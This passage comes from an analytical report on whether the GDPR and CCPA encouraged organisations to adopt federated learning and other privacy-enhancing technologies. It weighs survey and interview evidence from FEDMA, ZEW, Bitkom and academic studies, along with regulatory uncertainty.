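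There is also evidence that firms used data differently after the GDPR, including some of the more careful estimates, but the changes are small. A shift of 1.6 percentage points in patents and 1.8% in sales could mean that a few firms changed a lot or that many changed slightly. They mostly switched to data-saving AI, compliance software and adapted products. There is good evidence about investors moving elsewhere, but little about anyone else doing so.

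This fits poorly with the idea that the GDPR pushed organisations in general towards federated learning, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a small number of them. Suppose the law led 500 of the 276,638 firms in Frey and Presidente's data to adopt the method. That would be a large increase for federated learning but only 0.2% of the sample, too few firms to show up in average profits or patents.

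### California and a test nobody has run

There is even less evidence on the CCPA. Martin and von Grafenstein discuss one study of its effect on AI firms, by Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2022), which covers companies that offer voice-controlled products. After California passed the law, companies with large stores of their own customer data improved more than the others in customer satisfaction and financial performance, and invested more. A suggested explanation is that the law made data harder to buy, which hurts companies that have none of their own.

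That agrees with the text of the CCPA, which puts its heavier duties on passing data to others. It also suggests that federated learning between companies could be difficult to arrange, because those without data would gain most from it, while those with data had just gained an advantage and had little reason to give it up. The study didn't measure whether any of them tried federated learning, and no study appears to have measured the CCPA's effect on the adoption of federated learning or other PETs.

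Comparing companies just above the CCPA's revenue threshold with companies just below it might reveal little about the law's effect on collaboration, because few businesses with revenue of about $27 million are likely to train models with partners, which could leave almost no cases to count.

A better test would compare federated projects that use personal data with those that don't, such as projects on molecules or factory machines. If the GDPR mattered, projects on personal data should have grown faster than the others after 2018, and by a wider margin in Europe than elsewhere. Comparing the two kinds within each region would also remove much of the distortion from America's AI boom, because a general rise in AI spending should affect both. Researchers would first have to compile a reliable list of real projects, including failed ones.

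## Surveys and interviews with organisations

Nobody has run that test, so the next best evidence is what organisations say about their own choices. The most quoted figure, that 92% use privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) to comply with the GDPR, comes from a survey in which no respondent reported using federated learning.

### The 92% figure

*The marketers’ perspective on unlocking Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) in personalised marketing* (2026) reports a survey by FEDMA, a Brussels trade association for companies that use data in marketing. Between June and August 2025, FEDMA asked its members and partners "For which use cases are you applying PETs?" and allowed multiple answers. Legal compliance was the most common answer, at 92%.

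FEDMA invited about 50 participants but doesn't state how many replied. The shares it gives for each technique are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 replies, so the 92% may stand for 23 people. They used these techniques:

| Technique | Share using it |
|---|---|
| Anonymisation and pseudonymisation | 76% |
| Aggregation | 64% |
| Data clean rooms | 40% |
| Synthetic data | 24% |
| Differential privacy | 16% |
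| Trusted hardware | 12% |
| Federated learning | None |
| Secure multiparty computation | None |

FEDMA's conclusion that companies adopt PETs mainly for compliance doesn't follow from its survey question, which let companies tick several uses without saying which mattered most. *Investigating the Factors Influencing Managerial Decisions to Adopt Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Lilova, 2022) sorts the motives in earlier research into moral reasons, concern for relationships with customers and others, and self-interest, which includes avoiding fines, protecting a reputation and keeping trade secrets. A company that ticked "legal compliance" may have had several of these motives.

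The survey suggests that the law encourages companies to use the techniques it names. FEDMA thinks this is why so many respondents use anonymisation and pseudonymisation, both of which appear in the GDPR. They are also fairly cheap, and a marketer can use them without finding partners. Federated learning has none of these advantages, so a company that strongly wants to comply may still choose something simpler.

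*Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, a paper by the Lisbon Council think tank, repeats the figure as the share of "organisations" that use PETs to support compliance. It names FEDMA's members as the source, but readers could easily assume the figure covers European businesses in general. It also acknowledges that "we still know too little" about the adoption and impact of PETs.

### Why federated projects start

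Interviews with people who have worked on federated projects are more useful, though the samples are small. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, spoke to 21 people between May and September 2025, mostly in healthcare and finance. They found that regulation is one of several things that lead an organisation to consider the method, along with its need for data, its readiness for new technology and the preferences of the people in charge.

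Projects did best when the organisation had an immediate, practical need for data. One researcher on a finance project thought it had failed because the researchers wanted a finished product more than the company did. Many healthcare organisations improved their handling of data during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the rules still made sharing hard, so they looked at federated learning and other PETs. This supports the claim that privacy law contributed to adoption, but not that the law was enough by itself. Kuo and colleagues name the GDPR and HIPAA as the laws driving interest, not the CCPA.

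The clearest statement of the GDPR's influence comes from European health research. For *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani (2026) interviewed 19 people who had built or used federated health-data networks, some for training models and others for statistical queries. One participant said that the federated approach often comes up in response to worries about the GDPR, and called this "a conversation about comfort". Data holders who would refuse to send records elsewhere may agree to talk if the records stay where they are.

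Some of that comfort has little to do with the law. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani found that data holders also join a network to keep control over who uses their data and for what. This later conflicts with researchers' wish for one quick decision on access, which the network can offer only if the holders give up some of their control.

*Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), an interview study of software practitioners, reports that laws such as the GDPR positively influenced their behaviour and company culture. This effect is broader than the adoption of any one technique, since a team that takes privacy more seriously might encrypt a database or delete old records long before it considers federated learning.

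### Why they stall

Concerns about the GDPR can prompt a federated project but also delay it. Participants in the health networks described long contract negotiations. In one consortium, lawyers in different countries had little trouble with the hospitals' own systems but took a long time to agree on who could use the central server and who was responsible for it. In another project, the application for ethics approval said that AI developers would not access the data, which became a problem once the team tried to build the network.

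Each organisation's legal team also has to agree, so one refusal can stop the whole collaboration. Kuo and colleagues heard that some people like federated learning because it might overcome regulatory limits, while others resist it because they care about the purpose of those limits.

Few people understand both the law and the technology, which is part of the difficulty. Lieftink, Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed seven experts on federated learning and seven on the GDPR in spring 2021 for *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes* (2024). Six of the seven technical experts had no experience with the GDPR, and six of the seven legal experts had none with federated learning. All 14 agreed that federated learning helps with storage limitation, but many were unsure whether the GDPR applied to it.

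FEDMA's respondents and the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed describe similar obstacles:

| Obstacle | FEDMA's survey of marketers | Interviews on federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 27% cite high costs and no clear return | Building data pipelines takes a lot of engineering work |
| Skills | Over 40% lack awareness or understanding of PETs; over 20% lack technical expertise | Few people know machine learning, networks and computer systems |
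| Suppliers | Over 40% don't know of any providers or tools | Suppliers exist, but many potential clients have never heard of the method |
| Credit from regulators | 72% would be encouraged by clear guidance, 60% by guarantees of lower enforcement risk | Meeting privacy rules is a recurring obstacle, and laws differ between places |

The exact figure for cost is 26.7%, which can't be a share of 25 people. It would fit 4 out of 15, so even fewer companies may have answered this question than the one about techniques.

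The Lisbon Council describes the third obstacle as a "shortage" of specialised providers, but FEDMA reported only that respondents were unaware of any. If providers exist but customers can't find them, public money for new suppliers wouldn't help much. Ten of the 21 people Kuo and colleagues interviewed worked for platforms that supply federated learning or similar tools, which also suggests that supply isn't the main problem.

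The cost of switching systems looks like a more basic obstacle than the law. Kuo and colleagues found that decision-makers may turn down federated learning even where regulation doesn't prevent it, because they would have to move away from systems that already work. Several practitioners also skip the stronger protections. A representative of one platform said the platform doesn't currently use techniques such as differential privacy because its projects don't require them, and that it reassures clients with accreditations, governance and the promise that no data leave. All the projects in the study relied on legal contracts between organisations that already had a relationship.

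Organisations that rejected federated learning early, such as a hospital that dropped the idea after one meeting, would be missing from these interviews. Kuo and colleagues spoke to people with experience of federated learning, and only four of them worked for organisations that owned the data. The ten platform representatives also have a reason to blame slow adoption on customers' ignorance rather than on their own products. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani recruited particularly from EU-funded projects, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured more visible projects.

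Other studies are no larger. *Unlocking the Potential of Collaborative AI* (2023) used a focus group and five expert interviews. *Identifying Practical Challenges in the Implementation of Technical Measures* (2023), which covers privacy compliance in general, used 16 interviews and a survey with 25 replies. Studies of this size can show which reasons exist, but not how common they are.

### What German firms say about the GDPR

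Germany has much larger surveys, though they ask about innovation in general. The research institute ZEW used a representative panel of firms in manufacturing and business services. According to ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, 35% said the GDPR had made innovation harder and 5% said it had made it easier. The answers varied a good deal by sector:

| Sector | Harder | Easier |
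|---|---|---|
| All firms | 35% | 5% |
| Finance and insurance | 59% | 11% |
| Publishing, broadcasting and film | 48% | Not reported |
| Consulting and advertising | 43% | Not reported |
| Information and telecommunications | About 35% | 15% |

Finance has the most complaints about the law and also an unusually high share of firms that found it helpful. ZEW suggests that the rules restrict these firms more because they handle a lot of data, but that they also depend on trust and security. Banks should therefore be among the most likely to look for a method that lets them use data within the rules, though they may instead innovate less.

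Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, reports far more discontent. In its 2025 survey of 603 firms, 97% said data protection took a lot of effort and 82% complained of uncertainty about what the GDPR requires. According to Bitkom (2026), 81% said the law made their business processes more complicated, up from 25% in 2016, before the GDPR applied.

The survey answers most relevant to federated learning are about shared data. Bitkom reports that 59% of firms had seen projects to build data pools fail, or had never started them, because of data protection rules, compared with 41% in 2020. If the GDPR pushes firms towards privacy-preserving collaboration, as is commonly believed, many of these firms should have turned to federated learning. The figure doesn't show whether any did, and "failed or never started" suggests that many gave up.

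Martin and von Grafenstein's review reports that 52% of Bitkom's respondents in 2024 said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% in 2022–23. It also reports ZEW's finding that the GDPR hindered or prevented AI use at 24% of firms in the information economy, up from 13% in 2020. The results are only roughly comparable because the samples and questions differ. Bitkom also lobbies for lighter rules and paid for its own survey. Since both organisations found an increase, the increase is more credible than either percentage.

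Trade associations can use different survey answers to argue for lighter rules. FEDMA's members say that PETs help them comply, so FEDMA argues that the law should reward PETs. Bitkom's respondents say that data protection stops their projects, so Bitkom argues for relief. A company that wants lighter rules has little reason to tell its association that the present ones work well, or that a project failed because its managers lost interest.

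### What participants told the EDPB

Companies could also give their views at an online event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation that the EDPB held on 12 December 2025. According to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026), 61 of the 115 participants came from companies or business associations. The rest were 17 participants from law firms, 14 academics, 8 from NGOs or consumer organisations, 7 from the public sector and 8 others.

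Most participants found PETs useful but agreed that using one doesn't take personal data outside the law. Businesses would have gained from arguing the opposite, so this is fairly strong evidence that organisations following the subject no longer believe the strong form of the compliance claim. It is weaker evidence about a typical hospital or bank, which wouldn't send anyone to such an event.

They disagreed about nearly everything else that would affect a federated project, including whether a processor must take the controller's perspective, how far to trust contracts that forbid reidentification, and whether hacking counts as a means of identification. The EDPB doesn't say how many people held each view.

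Several participants asked regulators for concrete examples of PETs they could rely on. Inside Privacy adds that an official from Italy's data protection authority invited participants to send in technical examples of effective pseudonymisation.

### Whether legal uncertainty weakens the incentive

The Lisbon Council argues that uncertainty about how regulators will react discourages investment. It says companies have no reason to build a tool that processes data entirely on people's devices "with zero risk" if they still have to ask for consent. FEDMA makes a similar complaint about the EU's separate rule on reading data from devices. The argument applies only partly to federated learning, because phones in a federated system send out model updates and the risk isn't zero.

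Whether privacy law gives an organisation a financial reason to choose federated learning can depend on how likely it thinks the regulator is to give credit for it. Suppose a bank puts the expected legal cost of pooling its records with other banks at €500,000. A federated system would cost €300,000 more to build, but would remove that legal cost if the regulator gave full credit for it. If the bank is sure of that credit, federated learning saves it €200,000. If it sees only a 50% chance, the expected legal saving falls to €250,000, less than the extra €300,000 to build the system.

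But the bank may be unsure about pooling too. If its lawyers raise their estimate of the expected cost of pooling to €1 million, a 50% chance of credit is worth €500,000, and federated learning is the better choice again. Uncertainty about pooling therefore strengthens the incentive to use federated learning, even though uncertainty about federated learning weakens it. If the shared model is worth only €400,000 to the bank, then at the original costs and a 50% chance of credit, neither option is worthwhile and the bank does nothing.

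The surveys and interviews contain signs of all three. Doubts about pooling data led hospitals to discuss federated networks, but doubts about those networks then prolonged the talks. Many German firms apparently abandoned their data pools without replacing them. The uncertainty has also lasted a long time. Inside Privacy notes that the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation and pseudonymisation were already in its work programmes for earlier years. FEDMA's *Unlocking Privacy Enhancing Technologies in marketing and advertising* (2026) reports that the parties to the SRB case withdrew it after the CJEU sent it back to the lower court, which closed it without further clarification.

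Still, uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. FEDMA describes the rules on anonymisation as unclear and very hard to meet, yet 76% of its respondents use anonymisation or pseudonymisation. Companies evidently accept some legal doubt when a technique is cheap and familiar. The 72% who said guidance would encourage them were also answering a hypothetical question, and their answer committed them to nothing. Clearer rules would probably help a hospital that already wants a shared model and can afford one, but they would do much less for a company that sees no return.

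### Whether clearer exemptions would mean more data collection

According to the Lisbon Council, critics of the industry fear that companies would use PETs to collect huge amounts of personal data without asking. If pseudonymised data no longer counted as personal, a company could track people's behaviour for years without giving them a clear way to opt out.

Murphy and Shrishak (2026) argue in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that PETs often fail to protect privacy when people reduce it to confidentiality. Their examples are Google's Privacy Sandbox and Apple's NeuralHash, a proposal to check photos on people's phones against known images of child abuse. Running the check on the phone keeps the photos confidential but leaves open whether the phone should check them.

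FEDMA's own statements give some support to Kollnig and Inverarity's warning that PETs may encourage organisations to collect more data. FEDMA wants regulators to accept that, when a company relies on legitimate interest, a PET that greatly reduces risk can outweigh users' expectations. It also promotes PETs as a way for companies to reach valuable datasets they couldn't use before, and 28% of its respondents said PETs had helped them start new partnerships. For a sepsis model, though, wider use of data is the purpose of using PETs.

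A regulator could give clearer guidance without exempting anyone from existing duties. It could publish worked examples of federated systems that passed or failed its tests, including the number of clients, the protections used and the attacks tried. FEDMA asks for some of this guidance, including on when data protected by PETs remain personal and who is a joint controller in federated learning. Such examples would reduce hospitals' legal costs without letting advertisers collect any new data.

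An exemption for pseudonymised data would probably do little for federated learning, because most of FEDMA's respondents may already use a technique that would qualify.
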